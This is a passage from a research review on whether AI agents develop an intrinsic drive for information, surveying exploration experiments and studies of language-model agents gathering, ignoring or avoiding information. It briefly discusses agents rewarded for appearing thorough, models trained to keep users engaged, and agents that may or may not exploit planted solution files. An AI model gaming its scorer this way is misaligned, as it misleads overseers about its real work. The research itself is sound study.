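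The result also depends on the diagram representing the agent's actual utility. If users give higher ratings to agents that run more checks, an agent that values ratings has a reason to run them even when the information is useless. An information drive would appear in the diagram as an extra utility node that depends on what the agent knows. So when an agent gives something up to gather information that the diagram shows to be useless, either the agent is not optimal or the diagram leaves out part of its utility.

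### Evidence from inside the agent

Researchers can also examine an agent's network directly with a probe, a simple program meant to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe that could detect whether a language model needed a tool, even when the model failed to act accordingly. In the two-box game, a probe might show that an agent has registered that its choice is locked and still pays to look, which would make misunderstanding a less likely explanation. But a probe shows only that information is present in the network. The agent's choice may not depend on that information, and the probe would not distinguish a drive from a habit.

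Steering is a more direct way to test causes. Researchers find a pattern of activity that goes with some behaviour, then strengthen or weaken it while the agent is working. Suppose that strengthening one pattern made an agent pay more for useless answers about boxes, files and strangers' birthdays, without changing how useful it thought they were or how much it paid for blank notes. This would be good evidence that one preference lies behind all three kinds of purchase. Weakening the pattern in an otherwise untouched agent would be a better test, because strengthening it too much might create behaviour that the agent would never show by itself. Steering could also have too broad an effect, as the current in the monkeys' habenula did when it lowered the value of the whole offer.

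Some agents have a learned reward that researchers can change. If removing the part that rewards new information stops an agent from giving up other rewards to gather useless information, that part was probably responsible. The result is harder to interpret if researchers have to retrain the agent, because retraining could remove a habit as easily as a drive. If a separate program scored the agent's work during training, researchers could also have it score two records that differ only in one useless search. If it scores the record with the extra search higher, training rewarded the agent for appearing thorough.

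### Which tests AI agents have taken

Chu and Huang offered AI models checks that could not improve later decisions. Some models bought most of the checks, while another behaved almost optimally. Zhang tested agents with harmful information. Neither experiment measured how much an agent would give up for each bit of information.

Researchers have also given language models the Horizon Task, but mainly to study how they explore. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that models explored less than people near the end of one longer slot-machine game. We would expect roughly this from an agent that explores only when the information is useful, though the models also explored more randomly than people.

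Tests of the other cases are less complete. Zhang, Wan and colleagues charged agents a single fixed price for each search. Chu and Huang compared audits with ordinary work, which only approximates a choice between paying for a fact and getting it for free. None of these studies separated good news from bad, or combined a locked choice with rising prices and different odds. The probe for tool use measured whether a model needed information. To detect an information drive, a probe or steering experiment would have to measure whether the model wanted information it didn't need.

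## Whether training for reward alone produces a drive for information

Agents rewarded only for success at a task can still learn to explore. Most experiments on this use meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent with memory trains across many tasks so that it learns how to learn within each new one. The agent explores because what it finds helps it earn more reward later. It may or may not also come to value information for its own sake. The experiments mostly measured how well agents performed rather than what they would give up for information.

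### Three conditions for exploring without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, propose that an agent trained only for reward will explore under three conditions:

1. The task repeats, so what the agent learns early is useful later.
2. The agent remembers its earlier attempts.
3. Training gives credit to early exploration for rewards that arrive much later.

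A language model with 3 billion parameters was trained to predict the reward from each possible action and take the action with the highest prediction. In one task, it chose among three slot machines, each with its own chance of paying out. In the other, it crossed a frozen lake, a grid with holes in it, and received a reward of $1/t$ for reaching the goal in $t$ steps. After each attempt, there was a fixed chance that new machines or a new lake would replace the old ones. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that already knew the best actions.

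When the task lasted 30 attempts on average, the model scored 0.70 with the slot machines, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard method for such games. On the lake, the model typically wandered widely in its first few attempts and later kept to paths that led to the goal. In some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring.

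The scores fell when the tasks changed more often:

| Average attempts before the task changed | Slot machines | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Reducing the model's memory had a similar effect. With the slot machines, the score stayed above 0.5 until the model could see only its last 32 tokens (the small units in which it reads its past actions and rewards), at which point it fell to about zero. On the lake, where attempts take up more memory, the score fell from 0.67 with 1,024 tokens to 0.12 with 256.

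Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition or memory, but this is doubtful because they inferred exploration mainly from reward. If the slot machines change after every pull, nothing the agent learns can help it, and no machine is better than another on average. An agent that seeks novelty and one that ignores it would therefore both score about zero. An agent that forgets what it finds will also score badly however much it explores. So these results show that exploring stopped being useful, but not that the agents stopped doing it. A drive for information would appear as continued exploration in these conditions, where the information has no use.

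### Exploring without valuing information

Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by training the model to count only the reward from its current attempt. This lowered the score on the lake from 0.67 to 0.41 but made no appreciable difference with the slot machines. The slot machine result is surprising because an agent that ignores the reward from later pulls has no reason to try an unfamiliar machine.

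They attribute this result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. In ordinary Thompson sampling, which is the posterior sampling that Gwern describes, an agent acts on a random but plausible guess about each machine's payout rate. Suppose machine A has paid out on six of ten pulls and machine B has failed on its only pull. If every payout rate seemed equally likely at the start, the agent will play B next about 19% of the time, because one failure is weak evidence about B. If B has failed on all of five pulls, the agent will play it less than 2% of the time. An agent that always chose the machine with the higher average estimate would play A in both cases.

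Networks usually learn to predict average rewards, which should make them play A. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's predictions instead vary with incidental details of its history, almost as if it were drawing them at random from a range of plausible payouts. When they gave the model different random histories with the same machines, its choices varied a lot at first and less as it gained experience. This fits their explanation, though they acknowledge they have not established the mechanism theoretically.

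If they are right, an agent can explore without valuing information even as a means to reward. This complicates the test that offers an unfamiliar slot machine in the last round. Thompson sampling ignores how many choices remain, so an agent that uses it may try an unfamiliar machine on its last pull and seem to have an information drive. The two-box game is less likely to produce this mistake, because looking after the choice is locked can't win the agent anything. Once the agent has learned this, it has no reason to look in the hope of a payout.

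### When exploring means giving up an early reward

The slot machines in that experiment all looked equally good at first, so an agent gave up little by trying a new one. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studies games in which an agent has to give up a reliable reward to explore. In the simplest game, the agent makes 100 pulls on a set of slot machines. The first machine always pays 0.5. The others' payouts average 0 across all of them, but the best one pays much more than 0.5.

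RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method, rewards an agent for its total across all its attempts. In four of five training runs with this method, the agent learned to pull only the first machine, which reliably paid 0.5, and earned exactly 50 units. When the first machine paid 0 instead, agents trained the same way explored and did well. The agents could evidently learn to explore, but not when exploring meant giving up a reliable payment.

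The trouble starts because an untrained agent can't yet use what it discovers. Suppose an agent has ten pulls. A safe machine pays 0.5 every time, and a risky machine pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, with even odds. Always pulling the safe machine earns 5. An agent that tries the risky machine once and then always picks the better machine earns 11.25 on average. But if it picks the better machine only with probability $q$ on each of the last nine pulls, it earns

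$$9(2q-0.75).$$

Exploring earns more than always playing safe only when $q$ is above about 0.65. A beginner that picks at random has $q=0.5$ and earns 2.25, so training pushes it towards the safe machine. If it stops exploring, it gets no practice at using discoveries, so it may never reach that threshold.

Norman and Clune found the same problem in two harder games. In the first, agents could move blindly around a grid with hidden objects worth between −4 and 2 units, so finding a new object lost 1 unit on average. Agents trained with RL² and another standard method rarely moved. In the second game, a maze, each of three reward locations had a 70% chance of being a trap, and these agents learned to spin on the spot. A third method, HyperX, added a bonus for novelty that faded to zero during training. It averaged −0.2 on the grid, slightly worse than the other two methods' 0.2, and 0.07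 in the maze, slightly better than their 0.

Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting. The exploiting policy learns to earn as much as possible from what the exploring policy has found. The exploring policy gets credit when its discoveries help the exploiting policy do better than before, and its own losses don't count against it. After training, the developers choose how many attempts the agent should spend exploring before it switches. First-Explore earned 127.7 units with the slot machines, compared with 56.1 for RL². In the maze it scored 0.47, where perfect play would have scored at most 0.64.

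These results are compatible with those of Rentschler and Roberts, whose agents had less to lose by exploring. Their training method may also have helped exploration emerge, because their model learned from records of random play, which included the results of every action regardless of which it preferred. An RL² agent learns from its own choices, so it stops learning about a machine once it starts avoiding that machine.

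Training for reward can therefore produce an agent that explores too little or one that explores too much. When gathering information always means giving up a substantial early reward, training may discourage it even where it would be useful, and the agent is unlikely to develop a general drive for information.

The exploring half of First-Explore comes closer to having a drive, since it gathers information without regard to its own losses. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might try dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen despite penalties for them. But training still rewards only the information that helps the exploiting half. They also speculate that a well-chosen sequence of tasks could lead such agents to "develop intrinsic motivations such as an analogue of curiosity", but their experiments did not test this.

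### Counting only the best try

Exploration can also emerge when training gives an agent credit for its best try instead of its average one. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, call this objective ReMax. In their example, exactly one of two slot machines pays 1 unit and the other pays nothing. The second machine has a 75% chance of being the one that pays. With one try, an agent should always choose the second machine and expect 0.75. Now suppose it gets two independent tries and only the better one counts. If it chooses the second machine with probability $p$ on each try, it can expect

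$$0.75\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]+0.25\left[1-p^2\right].$$

This is highest at $p=0.75$, where it equals about 0.81. Choosing the same machine twice would give at most 0.75. With five tries, the best $p$ falls to about 0.57. Mixing helps only because the agent is uncertain which machine pays. If it knows, it should always choose that machine, however many tries it gets.

In larger games, an agent can't easily retry the same moment, so Nishimori and colleagues instead used the agent's own estimates of how each action would turn out. In Craftax, an open-ended game that demands long-term planning, their method reached 11.87% of the maximum reward. The standard methods reached 9.3% without a bonus for varied actions and did about as well as the new method with one, at between 11.7% and 11.9%.

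This is good evidence that agents can explore without a bonus, but much weaker evidence that they acquire a drive for information. The researchers themselves say that exploration in these larger games looked more like random variation than a deliberate search for information. Exploration also improved training on four simple arcade games, but during evaluation the agents always had to take the action they rated highest, so the results could not show whether the trained agents were still inclined to explore.

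### When a designer should reward curiosity

All these experiments used rewards that the researchers had chosen in advance. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider a process that also chooses the reward. They ask which reward a learning agent should receive if it is to do best by its designer's measure of success. The answer need not be the measure itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as

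$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right].$$

Here $A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward $r$, $E$ is an environment drawn from a range $P$, $h$ is the agent's whole life in that environment, and $F$ is the designer's measure of success. The process tries the rewards in a set $\mathcal R$ and keeps the one whose agents score highest on $F$ on average. If $\mathcal R$ includes a reward that copies $F$, the optimal reward can't do worse than that copy, and it may do much better.

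In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm on average, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently. Birds with this reward ate about 409 worms.

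The bird needed this reward because it learned and planned as if its current surroundings contained all the relevant information. It therefore did not keep track of which corridors it had already checked, and it kept expecting food where it had eaten before. The reward for neglected actions made it search systematically anyway. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) repeated the experiment and compared this bird with one that did keep track. The curious bird ate about 65% as many worms as the other, so curiosity made up for much, but not all, of the missing ability.

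Sorg and colleagues also varied how far ahead a bird could plan when it could see the worm. A different reward did not help birds that could plan at least eight steps ahead, because they could always plan a route to the food. It also did not help birds that could not plan at all. Birds between these extremes benefited from a liking for neglected actions, sometimes as much as from two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that the benefit of giving an agent goals other than its designer's disappears as the agent's limits disappear. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels' argument that evolution gives creatures tastes that make up for what they do not understand.

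The best reward can also discourage curiosity. In another experiment, two squares in the middle of a grid were dark, and the bird couldn't tell them apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the dark squares because it misjudged where it would end up. The best reward had a weight of −0.963 on places where the bird's predictions were poor, so the bird learned to walk around the dark squares. It ate more than six times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. A bonus for prediction error, like Schmidhuber's first design, would have drawn the bird towards the dark squares.

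These experiments show that a search that judges rewards only by how well they serve a designer's goal can select a reward for seeking novelty, and the result may count as an information drive. The worm-hunting bird's interest in neglected actions never fades, so it would probably keep checking elsewhere even if the worms began to appear always in the same place. But the researchers had already included neglected actions among the things the bird could be rewarded for, and the search could only set how much weight to give them.

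### Rewards that a network learns

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* used a less restricted reward function, a neural network that took an agent's whole history as input. The researchers adjusted this network so that agents starting from scratch would earn as much task reward as possible over their lifetimes. The network learned to reward agents for visiting new places until they found a hidden goal.

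Another of their experiments comes close to testing whether agents seek useless information. Each agent lived in a room with three objects, A, B and C, whose values stayed fixed throughout its life. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The agent had to try A and C to learn which was better. It also started without knowing B's exact value, but that information was useless because B could never be worth more than C.

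The learned reward encouraged agents to try A and C first and then return to the better one, and it discouraged them from visiting B throughout. It encouraged exploration selectively, as we would expect from training for task reward alone. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that an agent that gathers all information could spend its whole lifetime on irrelevant facts.

However, an agent that visited B instead of the better of A and C would lose about 0.65 units on average. A weak interest in B for its own sake would not outweigh that loss, so the experiment could have missed it.

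The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what the learned reward depended on. The learned reward did much worse when the network had information only about the present moment. In the experiment with three objects, it also did worse when the researchers optimized it for one attempt at a time, since that penalized any attempt that gave up reward to learn something. These results support two of Rentschler and Roberts' conditions, memory and credit for distant rewards.

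The learned reward also worked for agents unlike those it had developed with, including agents with reversed controls and agents that used a different learning algorithm. Agents that had learned a behavior instead of a reward did badly when the controls were reversed. If training stored an interest in information as a goal, that interest could likewise be more adaptable than a habit of searching, because the agent could pursue it in new ways.

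*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) extended learned rewards to simulated robot arms performing tasks such as closing a door. After brief training, arms with the learned reward succeeded more often than arms given detailed rewards designed by hand. This shows that the approach works beyond simple grids, but a learned reward can help by marking progress towards a goal, without encouraging curiosity.

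For most AI agents, developers choose the reward rather than having another learning process shape it, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour. Meta-reinforcement learning comes closer to having one learning process shape the reward for another, because slow training shapes a network that then adapts by itself within each task. Such a network could in principle develop something like an internal reward for exploring, but it could also learn directly when to explore. In the room with three objects, RL² agents, which learned their behaviour directly, did better than agents that started from scratch with the learned reward. There is therefore less need for training to give an agent a curious goal when it can shape the agent's behaviour directly.

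### Looking for a test with useless information

None of these experiments tested whether agents would accept a penalty to get a separate piece of information that could not help them. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a setting that could be adapted to test this, in which an agent sees the reward for an action only if it accepts a penalty. Some actions are unavoidable, so learning their rewards is pointless. The paper's algorithms estimate the value of each observation by comparing how well an agent would do with and without it. An agent that learned through training when to observe rewards could be tested in the same setting. If it understood that an action was unavoidable and still accepted the penalty to see its reward, that would be evidence of a drive for information.

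*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) came closer to such a test. A language-model agent could inspect up to 14 options before choosing one, and each inspection was deducted from the value of its choice. Before training, the agent found an option worth 93.29 within the first few inspections but still inspected all 14. Its stated reason was to be sure it wasn't missing a better one. The inspections used up 134 units, leaving it with −40.71. After training in environments of this general kind, it stopped after eight inspections, which used up 27 units, and chose the same option, leaving it with 66.29.

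The extra inspections could have turned up a better option, but they lowered the agent's score by more than they were likely to gain, perhaps because the agent misjudged its chances. This is a single pair of runs, chosen to illustrate what training had changed. Still, it suggests that training can reduce unnecessary inspections when each one lowers the agent's score, as it did with Lidayan and colleagues' slot machines. When searching carried no penalty, Tang and colleagues' model learned to search almost every time.

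A small change to Rentschler and Roberts' slot machines would provide a stricter test. Researchers could train an agent on machines that stay the same for 30 pulls, then tell it that the next pull is the last and let it pay to see what an unchosen machine would have paid out. The agent would also need enough practice with last pulls to learn that this information never helps. An agent that had learned to explore only for reward should stop paying for it.

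## What language-model agents do when they can look for more

A language-model agent can search the web, open files, run tests and ask its user questions, so it has many chances to gather more information than it needs. It has learned from the writing of curious people, and its developers may have rewarded it for thorough work. If this training had given it a strong, general drive for information, we would expect it to regularly gather too much. In recent experiments, agents gathered too much in some situations and too little in others.

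### Settling too early

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 2024 in which language models explored inefficiently even in simple games of repeated choice. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025.

In one experiment, an agent had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two helpers. The agent did not know that one helper answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each helper and how well each had done. GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small open model tended to pick a helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, whereas a good explorer would try both for a while and then mostly use the better one. Over 30 runs, each model used the better helper either almost every time or almost never.

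An agent can easily get stuck this way. Suppose it tries each helper once and from then on uses whichever has the better record. There is a 20% chance that the better helper gets its first question wrong and the worse one gets its first question right. The better helper's record is then 0%, and the other's can never fall that low, so the agent never returns to the better helper and ends up with about 25 correct answers instead of 30.

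An agent with a drive for information would be drawn to the helper it knew less about, so this behaviour counts against a strong drive, at least for information about helpers. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, agents told to balance exploring against using what they knew often did worse than agents that picked partners at random. The researchers got better results when a separate algorithm chose the partner, with a bonus for those it was unsure about.

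### Choosing what to learn

Those agents were given a task, whereas *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let players decide what to learn. It compared five models with 175 people who had played a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, picked two or four ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. The people got no extra payment or course credit for learning recipes. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions.

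People moved among the potions. They got 40% of their attempts right during the game and 64% in the surprise test. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3 32B got more attempts right than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, although it improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves.

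Trying an unsolved potion usually failed, while repeating a known recipe always succeeded. GPT-5 and Qwen3 therefore mostly repeated known recipes instead of trying to learn new ones, even though success earned them nothing outside the game. Gemini behaved as a curious player would, but a player who assumed the goal was to master every recipe would have behaved the same way.

The models' behaviour also depended on how much they reasoned. GPT-5 played with minimal reasoning. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 and Qwen3 to think through each turn, both did better in the surprise test relative to their performance in the game. Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the original on-screen version, and still concluded that models choose goals differently from people.

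### Asking about the wrong things

Later models also have trouble finding out what they need to know. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. Each agent had a short request and incomplete records. A simulated colleague had the missing facts but answered only specific questions, so the agent couldn't just ask whether there was anything else to know.

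Some of the missing facts changed the best plan and others did not. In one task, the first van had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best routes. The second van had to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the same routes were best either way. The researchers measured how much each fact mattered by asking how badly an agent could do without it. Let $\ell_0(x)$ and $\ell_1(x)$ be the losses from plan $x$ when the fact is false and when it is true, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 means that the plan can't be carried out. The fact is worth

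$$\Delta=\min_x\max\{\ell_0(x),\,\ell_1(x)\},$$

the loss that even the safest plan risks. If one plan is best in both cases, $\Delta$ is zero. This measure uses the worst case, whereas the value of information uses the average.

A fact can greatly affect the result and still not be worth knowing. In a task about blending sweets, the highest achievable profit was \$2,800, but it would have been \$3,250 at the outdated glucose syrup price in the records. The best blend was the same at both prices, so learning the new price would lower an agent's profit estimate without helping it earn more.

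Before submitting a plan, three of the models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't matter. The fourth asked almost no questions. In the larger tasks, the models no longer favored the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked about 11 questions per task in the larger tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out, although it planned very well when it was given all the facts at the start.

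The agent may have asked about the second van because it hadn't worked out that the answer wouldn't matter, so the question does not suggest a drive for information. The number of questions is better evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eight questions per task on average, even though questions did not lower its score and its colleague could send up to 15 messages. An agent that wanted information for its own sake would have had good reason to keep asking. By contrast, the model in *SAAS* came to search almost every time when searching carried no penalty. A general drive should make an agent both search and ask more, so the difference suggests that agents learn separate habits for different tools.

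### Overlooking the answer

Agents can also fail to use information that is directly in front of them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* describes an experiment in which researchers put a complete solution to each task where the agent would come across it. In tasks involving everyday apps, the help text described a command that returned the full solution. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of its attempts but used the command in only 0.5%. In command-line tasks, three models came across a solution file in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

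Agents that saw a solution and didn't use it generally didn't mention it. The researchers had another language model read what these agents wrote after seeing the solution, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, for example because the file might be a trap or using it might be cheating. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the user's request instead, so the agents were able to understand it.

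More reasoning made agents more likely to investigate. On the command line, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts with little reasoning and 37% with a lot. In software repair tasks, agents that could only type commands were more likely to look at a solution they had come across than agents that also had an editing tool, perhaps because the tool prompted them to start editing straight away. The researchers also tried three kinds of extra training meant to make agents respond to unexpected information, and none worked.

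Opening a file takes one command, and a file that contains the solution should interest any agent that wants to complete its task, whether or not it also wants information for its own sake. These agents therefore explored less than was useful for the task. The experiment doesn't rule out a drive for other kinds of information, but a strong general curiosity would be hard to reconcile with ignoring that file.

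### Buying information when it is worth it

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could judge when information was worth gathering. In one game, a prize was in one of three boxes. The model could check boxes before guessing, but each check multiplied the prize by a fraction $\gamma$. The best policy is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$, and otherwise to check that box.

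Suppose the chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If each check halves the prize, the model should guess at once and expect 0.6 of the prize, since it could get at most 0.5 after checking. If each check takes away only a fifth of what remains, checking is better. The model finds the prize on the first check 60% of the time and keeps 0.8 of it. Otherwise, a second check is enough to locate the prize and leaves 0.64 of it, so the model gets about 0.74 on average.

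When the model knew the odds, it followed the best policy in 94% of games if it could reason before acting, but in only 20% if it could not, because it failed to do the calculation. It followed the best policy in only 23% of games when it didn't know the odds, but this result is less informative because no player could reliably follow that policy without them.

Real tasks rarely give an agent the probabilities. In a second test, the model answered factual questions and could search for help, but searching multiplied its reward by between 0.1 and 0.65. Without reasoning, it searched on 97.7% of the questions, almost regardless of how much this reduced the reward. The same model searched on only 61.4% when it could reason first, so the higher rate may not reflect a strong appetite for information. Ding and colleagues then gave it an estimate of how likely it was to know each answer already.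 It searched about as often as before overall, but more when searching reduced the reward slightly and less when it reduced the reward a lot.

In a third experiment, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could run a small test to learn one detail of the format, or guess the format and run the code. Each test and each run reduced its reward. Whatever the sizes of these penalties, the model always tested something before running any code. Reinforcement learning with these penalties reduced the average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the trained model still always tested before running code. When the researchers trained it with estimates of the likely formats, it sometimes guessed first, and did so more often when the penalty for running code was small.

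This is a clear example of an information-gathering habit that survived training even though testing was penalised. The model that adapted to the penalties earned only 3.5% more reward than the one that always tested first, so training only weakly discouraged the habit. Since better estimates were enough to change the behaviour, the model probably tested first because it didn't know when testing was worthwhile.

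According to Zhang, a 2026 study by Seunghan Lee and colleagues found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision. But they may do this out of habit or miscalculation, as in Ding and colleagues' tests, rather than from an intrinsic drive.

### Knowing when to stop

Liu and colleagues studied the related problem of when to stop asking questions. One model played a doctor and questioned a simulated patient, while a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, decided after each answer whether to stop and make a diagnosis. At first, the second model rarely chose to stop, regardless of how much information it had about the patient.

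The model failed to stop at the right time because it couldn't recognize when it had enough information, not because it had an insatiable interest in patients. When the researchers asked it to tell conversations that contained enough information from ones that did not, it was right only 57% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

After ordinary training on examples of good stopping points, the model learned to stop just because the conversation was long. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last answer made a correct diagnosis at least 50 percentage points more likely, so the model should stop. In the other, they replaced the last question and answer with a less useful pair, so it should continue. With written explanations added to these examples, the model became much better at stopping when it had enough information, and it also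 improved on skin conditions that were not in its training.

The same method also taught a small model when to stop reasoning about competition mathematics problems, and the model got more of them right while writing less. Models therefore seem able to learn when to stop, and neither experiment showed a preference for more information that resisted training.

### When looking does harm

*Seen Is Set in Stone* uses time-travel puzzles to test whether agents avoid information that would hurt them. Zhang wrote 60 puzzles with the help of a language model. In 30 of them, one record is a trap, because reading it may prevent the agent from changing the fact it needs to change. A perfect player succeeds in 90% of these puzzles, but in only 41% if it has to read the trap first. Never reading anything gives a 66% success rate, since many of the puzzles also contain a record that the player needs.

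Five models played each puzzle 12 times under each set of rules. In the harmless version, reading a record only provides information. In another version, every record has a note specifying what can no longer be changed once the model reads that record.

| Model | Read the record, harmless version | Read the trap | Read the trap despite notes | Success with trap, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 89% |
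| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet understood the rule. After reading a trap that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make that change. Sonnet tried in about two fifths of such cases, but nearly always wrote that the attempt would fail, often adding that there was no harm in trying. However, all three models failed to apply the rule before they read.

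In one puzzle, the agent needs calligraphy scrolls framed and a wall booked, but it can arrange only one of the two. Haiku wrote that arranging the framing immediately would succeed about 60% of the time. It also wrote that the framer's photo might show the scrolls unframed, in which case the task could not succeed. It then looked at the photo, which cut its chance of success to 30%. In the same puzzle, DeepSeek Flash wrote that looking could only make things worse, and it did not look.

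Haiku, Luna and Sonnet did less harmful reading when given a general reminder that reading a record can make some changes impossible, even though Haiku's decision resembles that of someone who can't resist looking. When the reminder appeared once, with the rule, it removed between a third and a half of the harmful reading. When it appeared on every record, the three models read the trap only 3%, 6% and 1% of the time, respectively. They still read the records they needed, so the reminder hadn't simply put them off reading.

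A drive for information also doesn't explain why Sonnet read the record more often when reading was harmful than when it was harmless. Zhang noticed that models tended to read traps when they wrote less before acting, and Sonnet wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku. This suggests that Sonnet read the traps because it thought too little, though Zhang did not control how long the models reasoned. The exact rates also depend on wording, since Sonnet read the trap even more often when Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning.

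GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, was the only one that kept reading regardless of what was in the notes. It also often attempted changes that its own earlier actions had made impossible, and sometimes failed to give a valid answer, so it probably didn't understand the puzzles well enough for its choices to reveal a preference.

The harmless version also provides some evidence. In 22 of its 30 puzzles, the record was free to read but useless, and in the other 8 the agent needed it. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played it almost perfectly, so they must have read the record nearly every time they needed it. Those 8 puzzles account for about 27 percentage points of their overall reading rate, so they read the free but useless record only about 20–30% of the time. An agent that wanted information even slightly would have read it much more often, unless it had no interest in this kind of fact.

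### Agents with nothing to do

All these agents had a goal or at least a game to play. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and told them they could do what they wanted. The agents could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Each time an agent finished a response, the program restarted it with its own last message, for ten cycles in total. Szeider ran each of six models three times.

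Their behaviour fell into three patterns:

- Seven runs turned into projects. OpenAI's o3 read its freedom as a chance to build up knowledge about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote code for it that it had no means of running, and looked for bugs.
- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and called the failed prediction a fascinating result.
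- Seven runs became philosophy. Claude Opus 4.1 went from the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced to the question of what kind of consciousness it might have.

All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. This consistency across runs with the same instructions is weaker evidence of settled interests than it would be across three people, because Szeider ran the models at settings that made their output vary little.

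The instructions also encouraged exploration. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore, so an agent that spent ten cycles exploring may have been following instructions. Szeider thinks the agents most plausibly learned to reflect on themselves from human writing. That writing includes many stories and essays about machines that wake up with no purpose and wonder what they are, which a model could imitate. One way to separate these explanations would be to describe the agent as designed for tidying or for rest and see whether it still explored.

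The agents could get new information only from the operator, yet o3 sent fewer than one message per run on average, GPT-5 about two, and Claude Sonnet 4 about eight. No agent in any of the 18 runs asked for more abilities, such as web search. These omissions may be more informative than what the agents did, because an agent with a strong drive for information and no other task might be expected to ask. However, these were 2025 models in short runs, and they may have assumed their tools were fixed.

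### A curious manner

Chatbots often sound curious, partly because developers want them to. Anthropic, for example, has said since 2024 that it trains its Claude models towards character traits including curiosity. Such training can change how a model talks about ideas without making it give up anything to learn more about them.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* measures how often curious questions appear in conversation. The researchers collected questions from four sets of chats, including one in which people wrote the assistant's replies. They counted a question as curious if it explored an idea, such as why something happened or what else might explain it, but not if it only kept the task moving, such as by asking which format to use. Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curious. They were most common in conversations about research, reasoning and study.

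Many of these questions don't seek information the model lacks. A good tutor might ask "What assumptions are you making?" to make the other person think. Users also tended to write longer and more exploratory replies after curious questions than after others. The researchers don't claim that the questions caused this, but a developer who trained a model to keep people engaged might end up rewarding curious questions simply because such replies follow them.

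Models can also write curious questions when asked. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) asked models to pose as people from 18 countries and write questions on topics such as family or health. The models' questions were more open-ended than those real people had posted online, and varied less from country to country. Further training on question data, with 1,000 examples per country, closed up to half the gap between one model and real people.

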